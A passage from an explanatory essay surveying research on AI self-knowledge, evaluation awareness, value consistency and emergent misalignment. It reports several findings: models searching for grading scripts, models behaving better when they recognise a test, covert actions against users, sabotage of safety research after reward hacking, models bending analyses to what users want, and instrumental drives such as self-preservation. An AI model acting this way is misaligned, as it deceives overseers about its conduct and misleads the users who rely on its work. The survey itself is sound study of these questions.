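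A chess program has a single goal, to win, but it doesn't examine every sequence of moves. It estimates how promising a position is and concentrates on the best lines of play. Heylighen's argument shows that an intelligent mind needs many such judgements about what is worth attending to, but all of them could still serve one final goal.

*orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post about an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, makes the point that an agent ready to pursue any goal has to learn about everything, while an agent with one fixed goal can ignore whatever is irrelevant to it. Complete independence of abilities and goals is therefore one end of a trade-off, and most practical systems will fall somewhere short of it. But here the goal shapes what the agent knows, so it doesn't follow that learning more would change the goal.

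Taylor expects intelligence to reduce inconsistency, while Heylighen thinks conflicting values are a strength, because they stop a mind from going to extremes and help it adapt. His examples include people who eat freely when hungry but remember their diets when they are less hungry. Wanting food more when hungry isn't inconsistent, and nobody could exploit it to drain someone's money, unlike the preferences of the man who kept paying to swap drinks. So a mind could lose its circular preferences and still want different things in different situations.

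Heylighen also says that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, because they learn human values and human knowledge from the same texts. He argues that if someone asked one of them for a plan to maximise paperclip production, it would choose each step for its plausibility, so it would never suggest using people as raw material. This argument covers only one kind of AI, so it doesn't refute the thesis, which is about possible minds. It also depends on how developers train the model. If they reward it for completing tasks as well as for imitating text, it may learn steps that work but that no human author would have written. Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which an AI finds a loophole that earns a reward without doing what its designers intended.

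The two evolutionary arguments lead to opposite expectations because they are based on different assumptions about selection. Heylighen thinks that users and developers select AI for usefulness, which favours submissive systems with no drive to survive or dominate. In the essay inspired by Land, AIs compete for resources, which favours those that seek more intelligence and options. Both pressures could act on the same system if a company chose an AI because customers liked it and then used it to compete with other companies' AIs.

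## Do more capable AI models know themselves better?

The self-modelling argument assumes that a mind understands itself better as it becomes more intelligent. Researchers can test this on language models, the programs behind chatbots, in ways they can't test it on people. They can compare small and large versions of one model, pause its training to question it, and alter its internal state to see whether it detects the change.

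In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using examples of good answers, comparisons between better and worse ones, and rewards for solving problems. The most capable models tend to have had more training of every kind and to have more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. So when a strong model knows itself better than a weak one, the reason may be its size, its training or both.

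A model might describe how it usually behaves, detect what is happening inside it, or recognise its situation, such as when someone is testing it. It could be good at one of these and bad at the others.

### Describing its own behaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained to behave oddly can sometimes describe the odd behaviour without being trained to do so. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues used three of that team's set-ups in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it had to get someone to say "ring" or "spring" without saying the word itself. They then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. Even when the training changed only one layer of the network, the researchers classed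 100% of the answers about gambles as self-aware, 85% of those about code, and 56% to 66% about the game.

But adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, produced nearly the same answers without training. A pattern that pushes a model towards risk might make it both choose the risky gamble and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without the model ever examining its own choices. The patterns for gambles and for code were unrelated, and neither worked well for the other task. This looks more like several narrow effects than a general ability to know oneself.

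Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models know their ordinary behaviour. They measured nine models on nine sets of tests, covering such things as bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users. For example, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, separately for each academic subject. Then they asked the model to predict these rates, and compared its predictions with several alternatives:

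| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour | Chance of ranking two situations correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | .04 | 51% |
| Its report about AI agents in general, from the same description | .16 | 55% |
| Its prediction about itself after seeing the exact test questions | .24 | 58% |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general after seeing them | .28 | 59% |
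| Other models' predictions about themselves after seeing them | .35 | 61% |
| Other models' measured behaviour | .53 | 68% |

The last column is only approximate because it uses the formula applied earlier to test scores and job performance. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did. Blandfort and Pawar think the models have learned how AI assistants behave in general, probably from text about them. Models did give more flattering answers about themselves, estimating their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic AI agent.

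These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the individual share of a model's behaviour as

$1 - \left(\dfrac{r_{\text{others}}}{c}\right)^2$

where $r_{\text{others}}$ is how well other models' behaviour predicts this model's, and $c$ is the highest correlation possible given the noise in the measurements. The share was about 4% for which subjects a model finds hard, but as much as 97% for whether it keeps to a policy while carrying out a task. On the policy tests there was plenty for a model to know about itself, yet self-reports correlated with behaviour at only .01 and .08.

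The more capable models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not clearly know themselves better than the smaller ones. On the four sets of tests that allowed a fair comparison, their self-reports scored only .02 higher, with an uncertainty range of −.12 to +.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Reasoning before answering helped two of the three predict their behaviour from the exact questions. It improved their predictions about AI agents in general just as much, so they seem to have become better at judging the questions rather than at knowing themselves.

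This still partly supports the premise. Yudkowsky's example of self-modelling was learning evolutionary psychology, which is general knowledge about one's own kind. A model that understands AI assistants understands itself to the extent that it is a typical assistant. But this knowledge won't reveal a flaw unique to that model, and the self-modelling argument depends on the mind noticing its own habits.

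Training can give models more specific self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and the models did so better than other models trained on the same data. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) likewise treats untrained self-description as unreliable and trains models to report what they have learned. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models improved on the kind of question they had practised but not on others. The training also changed how the models behaved, so each was partly describing its earlier behaviour.

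### Noticing a planted concept

People can't easily check a report about someone's inner state, because only that person has access to it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, avoided this problem by creating the state himself. In a study that first appeared in 2025, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations when it received a request about a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a pattern $v$ that represents bread. He then added it to the activations $h$ while the model was doing something else:

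$h' = h + \alpha v$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the addition. The model had read that a researcher might inject a thought, and had to report whether it noticed one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent and the model reported the injection and correctly named the concept before mentioning that concept in any other way. The order matters because a model that had already started talking about bread, for example, could guess from its own words that the concept had been injected.

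Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the layer and injection strength that worked best. None of the standard Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injected patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. So something inside the model had affected its report, though it may have invented other details, such as how the thought felt.

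The two Opus models did best, and they were the newest and most capable of the nine that Lindsey compared, which fits the idea that more capable models know themselves better. Among the other seven, though, more capable models did not consistently do better. Lindsey ran the tests before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, so his comparison doesn't include that model or any that Anthropic has released since.

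Other researchers have repeated the basic result on models whose internal workings are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection 54% of the time and Llama 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple". It seems to have detected that something was odd without identifying what it was. Injections also led Qwen to make other false claims. With one strong injection, 29% of the time it reported feeling as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

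*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether such models detect a change in their own activations or just something unusual. The researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some subject, without altering its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections too. Neither model could reliably tell the two apart even when offered "the text manipulated me" as a separate answer, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. The researchers also note that if reporting injections proved introspection, Llama-3.1-70B would be substantially better at it than the version of Claude that Lindsey tested. That would be surprising if this ability rose steadily with intelligence.

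### What makes a model better at detecting its internal state?

Larger models may know themselves better. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that larger Gemma models were better at comparing the strength of injections on a harder set of concepts. Accuracy was about 85% with 2 billion parameters, 90% with 4 billion and 95% with 26 billion. All three models are small and their scores are already close to the maximum, so these results don't show how much size matters for frontier models.

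Post-training seems to matter more for the question Lindsey asked, since his models showed no net success before it. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found the same in Gemma3-27B, which before post-training reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. They then tested a model called OLMo after each stage of its training. It didn't learn to tell when there had been an injection by copying good answers, but it did by learning from pairs of better and worse answers.

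They also weakened the internal pattern that makes the finished Gemma model refuse requests. Correct detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues suspect that training a chatbot to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts. The change did not make Gemma more intelligent, and stronger injections made the altered model incoherent. So a model's score on a self-awareness test can rise sharply without the model becoming more capable. Models may also detect more than their answers show. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in the probabilities that models gave to possible answers, and Lederman and Mahowald found that the odds of "yes" rose inside models that ultimately answered "no".

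On an easier task, a model did get better at reporting an internal state as it learned more. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues showed OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. Early in pretraining, it was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. After pretraining and some further training, but before any post-training, it was right 89.6% of the time, though its size hadn't changed.

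That rise may have little to do with self-knowledge, because a model so early in training can barely answer any question. Rubin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. The classifier was 98.3% accurate when the model was still guessing, and 37.2% accurate before the model had learned anything. The alteration leaves an obvious trace, and the model may only have needed to learn to turn that trace into an answer. The result also depends on where in the network the researchers make the change. When they made it at layer 6 instead of the first layer, the trained model scored only 37.7%.

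Reading an artificial trace is also much easier than explaining one's own decision. A model may be able to put only some of its states into words. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues proposed a way to find which ones in *Verbalizable Representions Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which compares these states to the small part of human thinking that people can describe and reason with. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the team averaged each activation's effect on the model's later output across many contexts to find which concepts the model is ready to mention. Most of the model's processing lies outside the states it can put into words. If that is right, a model could become far more capable through processing that it cannot describe.

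### Recognising a test

A model that detects when it is being tested has accurate information about its situation, though not necessarily about its own character. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for an internal signal that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. Across 15 models, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, they reported that this signal grew predictably stronger with model size. They left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, partly because their training data might have included some of the test material.

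In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) added Qwen back, tested more model sizes within a family, and asked the models directly whether each prompt was a test.

| Model | Parameters, in billions | Internal signal | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | .71 | 56% |
| | 1.5 | .79 | 49% |
| | 3 | .79 | 48% |
| | 7 | .69 | 59% |
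| | 14 | .75 | 62% |
| | 32 | .73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | .76 | 77% |
| | 9 | .66 | 61% |
| | 27 | .59 | 51% |

A signal score of .50 means the signal doesn't separate tests from ordinary prompts at all, and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly. With 400 prompts, chance alone could move the share of correct answers about five percentage points above or below 50%. The Qwen models show no steady trend with size, and both measures fall as the Gemma models get larger. Manek ran two checks for memorised test material and found no sign of it. So the predictable rise with size looks doubtful, at least in models this small.

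Size may change how models recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found that smaller models relied on a prompt's format, while larger ones often reasoned about its context. A small model that has learned what exam questions look like may therefore do well on a benchmark of test recognition but fail to recognise a realistic test.

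Models' awareness of being tested increases most clearly when they are trained to solve problems by reasoning. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2025) reports that the rate at which a model showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental capabilities training run with no safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) extends the finding to o3 and newer models. According to OpenAI, this kind of reasoning increased during their capabilities training in many different environments.

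A single training run doesn't change a model's size, so size can't explain the rise to 20.6%. Greater intelligence might, since a better reasoner should notice more clues. But this training rewards a model for output that a grading program accepts, so thinking about the grader can also earn reward. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models search for grading scripts during tests and reason about what the grader will accept. A model that does this isn't necessarily more intelligent than one that doesn't. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training two models to the same level of ability, with only one able to earn reward by studying the grader.

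### Does self-knowledge change what a model does?

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. The joint study trained OpenAI's o3 against covert actions, in which a model secretly works against what people want. These fell from 13.0% of cases to 0.4%, while awareness of being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The researchers then edited the model's written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks that the situation might be a test, and rarer when they inserted such remarks. So some of the improvement probably came from the model noticing that it was being tested.

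A model that gets better at recognising tests may look better behaved to its developers while acting as before everywhere else. This is a change in its conduct but not obviously in its character, much as slowing down for speed cameras doesn't make someone a more careful driver.

There is less evidence that a model's knowledge of its own mind changes what it does. Lindsey came closest to showing this when he put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident, but if he had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. Claude was apparently checking an earlier internal state before deciding whether to take responsibility for the word, though here the planted concept misled it.

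The self-modelling argument depends on a model finding a fault in itself and then correcting it. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on their own records, the models' behaviour changed, but the training could have caused that directly, without the models using what they had learned about themselves. A better experiment would leave the models' parameters unchanged. Researchers would show some models an accurate record of their own faults and others a record belonging to a different model, then see which group improved more. They would have to disguise the follow-up test, because a model that recognised it might behave well whichever record it had read.

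## Do more capable AI models have different characters and values?

Researchers can study a model's values without relying on its self-knowledge by giving it choices and recording what it picks. They can then compare the picks of more and less capable models. The results depend on how the researchers pose the choices, and a difference between two models may come from their training rather than their capability.

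### Fitting choices to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

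They then looked for utilities that would reproduce those choices. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, which allows for some randomness. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\dfrac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. If $x$ has an average utility of 1, $y$ has 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time. If the utilities also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit, the model's preferences are consistent, in the sense that they roughly follow a single ranking.

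Preferences were more consistent in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random would have them in 25% of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are circular. More capable models also gave gambles values closer to the average value of their possible results, as the expected-utility formula requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

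This is the trend Taylor would predict, but it doesn't tell us what the models rank highest.

More capable models had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because the models learn from overlapping text. More capable models were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, but their liking for other kinds of power didn't change with capability. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly.

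Mazeika and colleagues measured models' willingness to be changed by describing futures in which one of the model's own preferences had reversed. More capable models had a stronger tendency than less capable ones to dislike reversals of their strong preferences more than reversals of their weak ones. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that models resist being changed. A person may hate the thought of losing their religion without doing anything to prevent it.

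Random answers could explain part of both results. Suppose two models' true preferences correlate at 0.8. If half the variation in each model's measured preferences is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, but if only 5% is noise, it will be 0.76. So models could appear to converge just because more capable ones answer less randomly. Similarly, a model that answered almost at random would show no particular dislike of large reversals, whatever its attitude to being changed.

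### Criticism of forced choices

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't say that it has no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared two scales for measuring how a model values lives in different countries. The model's answers ranked the countries on the four-point scale, which forced it to favour some lives, but not on the five-point scale, which had a neutral midpoint. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. These answers made up 48.2% to 100% of the models' stated preferences.

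Companies teach chatbots not to rank nationalities, so a neutral answer may be a product of training. A person who refuses to rank their friends may still reveal a ranking when they have one spare ticket. But the tests show that a forced choice can't distinguish a strong preference from a slight one that makes no difference anywhere else.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences hold up when an outcome gets better or worse. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used an AI model to write three worse and three better versions of each. For example, a treatment that relieves a disease might become one that cures it. Each of the seven versions then competed with the same 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers the treatment to a new park, it should also prefer the cure to the park, so its chance of choosing the treatment should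 never fall as the treatment improves. This table gives the share of comparisons in which it never fell:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The full GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller relative, Mini. Even with reasoning on, it scored slightly below Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model that scored 60.0% without reasoning. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so they could make this judgment but didn't apply it consistently.

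Each percentage in a comparison comes from 20 choices, so one different choice can make a model fail the test. But a model that always preferred the park, however good the treatment became, would pass every time. Opus 4.6's choices changed little from one version to the next, which may account for some of its high score. So the results are good evidence that models are less consistent than *Utility Engineering* suggested, but weaker evidence about which models are the most consistent.

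### Choosing tasks and doing them

All these tests rely on a model's stated preferences, and its answers have no consequences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to some of the choices made by seven models and predicted the rest with 94.4% accuracy on average. A small Qwen model was about as predictable as the others. They then tried to improve the models' work by offering outcomes the models had stated they preferred, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues report in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) that this had no reliable effect.

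Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose a task and then begin it. When the models chose between questions to answer, circular preferences were rarer in more capable models (a correlation of −.67). But some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. If the order is random, a model that always does this will produce circular preferences as often as one that chooses at random. Without the models that had a strong tendency of this kind, the correlation was −.60 for questions. For professional tasks it was only −.25, which could easily be chance.

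The researchers prefer the results that include every model, because a model that picks options by their position is inconsistent whatever the reason. That makes sense for judging how far to trust a model's choices. But always picking the first option isn't a value, so losing that habit isn't a change of values.

Wang and colleagues also found differences that look more like character. They offered each model a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as putting 20 or 40 words in alphabetical order. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this gap was wider in more capable models. Wang and colleagues find this surprising, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. One possible reason is that a longer list of words offers more chances to make a mistake, whereas creative tasks such as writing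 metaphors have no wrong answers. In their "free time", more capable models also used their tools more and explored more topics.

The evidence on whether the models' preferences converge is mixed. All 20 models liked explaining concepts and avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. When they could write about anything, 84% of their essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. But among the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns when given a computer and web access, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

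### Consistent mistakes and random ones

A model with stable preferences may still act erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times and separated their errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. For answers that are numbers, the average squared error is

$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$

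where bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose the right answer is 10, and two models each answer twice:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
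| 13 and 17 | 25 | 4 | 29 | 14% |
| 9 and 13 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The second model is much more accurate, and its answers are no more scattered. Randomness makes up a larger share of its error only because most of its bias is gone. So a rise in that share doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more erratic.

Hägele and colleagues used science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and several sizes of Qwen3, and found that the random share changed as follows:

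| What increased | Random share of the error |
|---|---|
| Length of reasoning, or number of actions | Rose |
| Model size, on easy questions | Fell |
| Model size, on the hardest questions | Stayed the same or rose |
| Amount of reasoning the researchers allowed | Fell slightly in most models |
| Number of answers averaged together | Fell |

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the first row. To check, the researchers compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers had a higher random share, though they were about equally accurate. But the length may not cause the higher share, because a model that has become confused may then reason for longer.

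The effect of size on the hardest questions was noisy. Larger Qwen models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions the random part of their error shrank more slowly than the consistent part. The same happened when the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger ones improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it steadily.

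*Utility Engineering* finds that consistency rises with capability, while *The Hot Mess of AI* finds that it sometimes falls, but the two papers mostly measure different things. *Utility Engineering* averaged over repeated answers and checked whether the averages fitted a ranking. *The Hot Mess of AI* studied how the repeated answers differed. A model could reliably prefer curing a disease to building a park and still fail a hard programming problem in a different way each time.

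The two papers suggest different ways capable AI might go wrong. In *Utility Engineering*, capable models look more like agents that pursue what they value, including things nobody meant them to value. Hägele and colleagues expect more failures to resemble industrial accidents. But most of their evidence comes from tasks with a right answer, and a model that gets a chemistry question wrong isn't pursuing a bad goal. They also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, a capable model may learn it well and make mostly consistent errors.

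### Does reasoning change a model's values?

Many models can answer either immediately or after reasoning step by step, and the reasoning usually improves their answers to difficult questions. Researchers can therefore compare the same mind at two levels of ability, with the same memories and training, which psychologists can't do with people.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and priorities, and scored the answers on ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement. Step-by-step reasoning shifted the stated values of every model they tested this way. On average, the score for hedonism rose by 0.056 and the score for achievement by 0.047, while the score for power fell by 0.014. These shifts are small compared with the average distance between people on the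 ten values together, which was 0.527.

Reasoning moved the answers of models trained to follow instructions towards the human average, while the direction of the change was less consistent in models that had only been pretrained. Reasoning also made models about 12% less sensitive overall to the situation described in the question, but 13% more sensitive when the situation involved risk.

If reasoning temporarily makes a model more intelligent, a shift in its answers about values after reasoning could mean that intelligence changed its values, or only that the model expressed the same values more carefully. Someone who rushes through a survey might answer differently after thinking about it, without having changed what they care about. Any extra text can also affect a model's next words, so researchers could test whether the reasoning itself matters by having the model write something equally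 long but irrelevant before answering. The shift isn't a lasting change of character, since the model's parameters stay the same and it begins the next conversation as it was before.

In Ajayi and colleagues' tests, reasoning also made all three GPT-5.4 models more consistent, but it made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Both the strength and direction of reasoning's effect on values therefore seem to vary between models.

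### Capable models that bend to pressure

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) defines "integrity" as reaching the same conclusion from the same evidence, whatever anyone hopes to hear. Allen and Peterson invented data on hospital prices before and after a merger, so they knew the true effect. They asked 14 models to analyse the data, using three versions of the request. In one, they asked the models to determine the effect. In another, they told the models that the user wanted to show that prices had risen, and in the third, that the user wanted to show that they hadn't.

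The models that were most accurate on neutral requests often shifted most when the user wanted to show no rise. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects. Allen and Peterson found a similar pattern when they relabelled the hospitals as shops. They suggest that a model needs some sophistication to detect what result a user wants and identify which analysis choices would produce it.

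The measure may exaggerate the trade-off. If a model finds a 4% rise when the request is neutral and a 1% rise under pressure, its estimate has fallen by three-quarters, whereas a weak model that found almost no rise to begin with has little room to fall. The phrase "I want to show" is also ambiguous. A model might take it as a request to make the best case for one side, and a model that follows instructions better would make that case better. Even then, the model should say that the evidence points the other way.

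Even if the trade-off is real, capable models may not care less about the truth. Two models could have the same wish to please the user, with only one clever enough to work out how. That would be a change in conduct without a change in final goals, like Nora's switch from shouting to quiet humiliation, but it would still matter to anyone who relies on the analysis.

### Changing character without changing ability

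Small amounts of training can change a model's character a great deal. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and gets code with a hidden security flaw. The examples didn't discuss ethics. The researchers then asked the model a selection of questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of the answers said that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

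Training a model on examples of insecure code changed its character, but not when the user in the examples asked for the code for a computer-security class. The code was the same in both cases, so learning to write it wasn't what changed the model's character. Instead, the model may have learned that it was the sort of assistant that harms people who trust it, and then behaved that way elsewhere. Other researchers produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters, so it doesn't require great intelligence. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it.

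Research on persona vectors that Runjin Chen and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025 suggests how this might happen. Much as Lindsey did for concepts such as bread, they found a pattern in a model's activations for each trait, such as malice or flattery, and could add it to strengthen the trait or subtract it to weaken it. Training that made a model more malicious also moved its activations along the malice pattern. When they added the pattern during such training, the model picked up less of the trait, apparently because it no longer had to change to fit the examples. Its MMLU score barely fell.

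Researchers can also change a model's values deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations outside the training. Zhang and colleagues tried to shift two small models on each of the ten values, and changing the prompt was enough in 13 of the 20 cases.

These experiments show that character can change without a rise in intelligence. They don't show whether intelligence can rise without changing character, so they don't settle whether the change is inevitable.

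In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive and sometimes sabotaged safety research. But when the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat and mostly didn't become worse in other ways. So models can learn the same skill but develop different characters, depending on whether they are told during training that using it is acceptable.

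### More capable models also have different training

As with self-knowledge, a difference between a weak model and a strong one may come from the strong one's extra training. Suppose a model's score $V$ on some value depends on its capability $C$ and its post-training $T$:

$V = bC + cT$

If $T$ tends to rise by $d$ for each unit of capability $C$, a comparison of released models will show $V$ rising by $b + cd$ per unit of $C$. With the made-up values $b = 0$, $c = 0.5$ and $d = 0.8$, $V$ would rise by 0.4 per unit even though capability had no effect on it.

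Post-training seems to have a large effect on stated values. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after they learned to follow instructions. This training moved the values of Qwen models almost directly towards the human average, but moved those of early Llama models in a rather different direction. They also report that values became more concentrated from GPT-2 to GPT-5, but those models differ in size, data and post-training, so it's unclear which of these was responsible. The trend also isn't general. In a table of 22 models, the closed models, which are mostly more capable, had slightly more varied answers on average than the small open ones.

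Models of different ability from one company can have very similar preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes an audit by Kerche and colleagues, who had GPT-4o-mini choose between places in 20.3 million comparisons. Its choices differed from those of the larger GPT-4o by less than 3%. We'd expect this if the shared training mattered more than the difference in ability, though the audit covered only preferences about places.

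The confound also makes convergence hard to interpret. Strong models from rival companies may agree because intelligence leads them to the same values, or because the companies train them on much of the same text and reward them for being the same kind of helpful assistant. Wang and colleagues found that strong models tended to resemble each other in their preferences over professional tasks, and so did weak models. They mention differences in training as one possible reason, but they couldn't test it because they had no versions of their models from before post-training.

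Developers' safety reports on new models don't solve this problem. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's reports on Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos measure which tasks the models prefer, but they cover only Claude models and five features of a task, such as how difficult or harmful it is. Each new Claude model also differs from the last in both ability and training.

To separate the effects of capability and training, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same text, give each size several kinds of post-training, and measure the models' values at every stage. If values followed the post-training and hardly varied with size, capability would have little effect of its own. If models with different post-training became more alike as they grew, that would support the idea that values converge with capability, though only among models trained on the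 same text. The researchers would also have to check that the larger models weren't just better at recognising which answers their developers wanted.

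## What can be predicted about the goals of a very capable AI?

Comparing today's models isn't enough to show what a far more capable one will want. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* describes three other ways to predict an AI's goals. We might know what goal the designers chose and trust them to have built it in. The AI might be a copy of a human brain and keep that person's motives. Or some goals might be useful for so many purposes that almost any intelligent agent would pursue them.

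### Designers and human templates

Knowing what designers intend helps predict an AI's goals only if the designers can carry out their intentions. Developers today train language models by rewarding certain outputs rather than by writing in a goal, and the training may produce a different goal from the one they intended. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the example of programs that lost points whenever they were killed in a video game. They found ways to crash the game when they were about to lose, instead of playing better.

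Even a well-chosen reward can teach the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded another program for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it open more chests. When the researchers moved the program to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently come to value the keys themselves, a mistake known as goal misgeneralisation. Nobody could have discovered this by watching the training, because valuing keys and valuing open chests led to the same behaviour there.

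For the second route, Bostrom had in mind a computer copy of a particular person's brain, and he warned that copying or later enhancing the brain could corrupt its values. Language models are based on people more loosely, through the text they learn from. If they simply inherited human values from that text, their values should resemble those of some group of people. Zhang and colleagues compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. On their scale, the two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. The larger commercial models were mostly closest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, and only about a tenth of those surveyed were of this type. So learning from human text doesn't give a model typical human values, perhaps because post-training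 then favours some values over others.

### Goals that are useful for almost any end

Bostrom's third route relies on his instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same instrumental ones. Unlike the convergence claim, this thesis is about means, so it can be true even if AIs want completely different things for their own sake. His list of shared instrumental goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use unlimited resources to check again and again that it had made 32, if checking didn't require giving up anything else it cared about.

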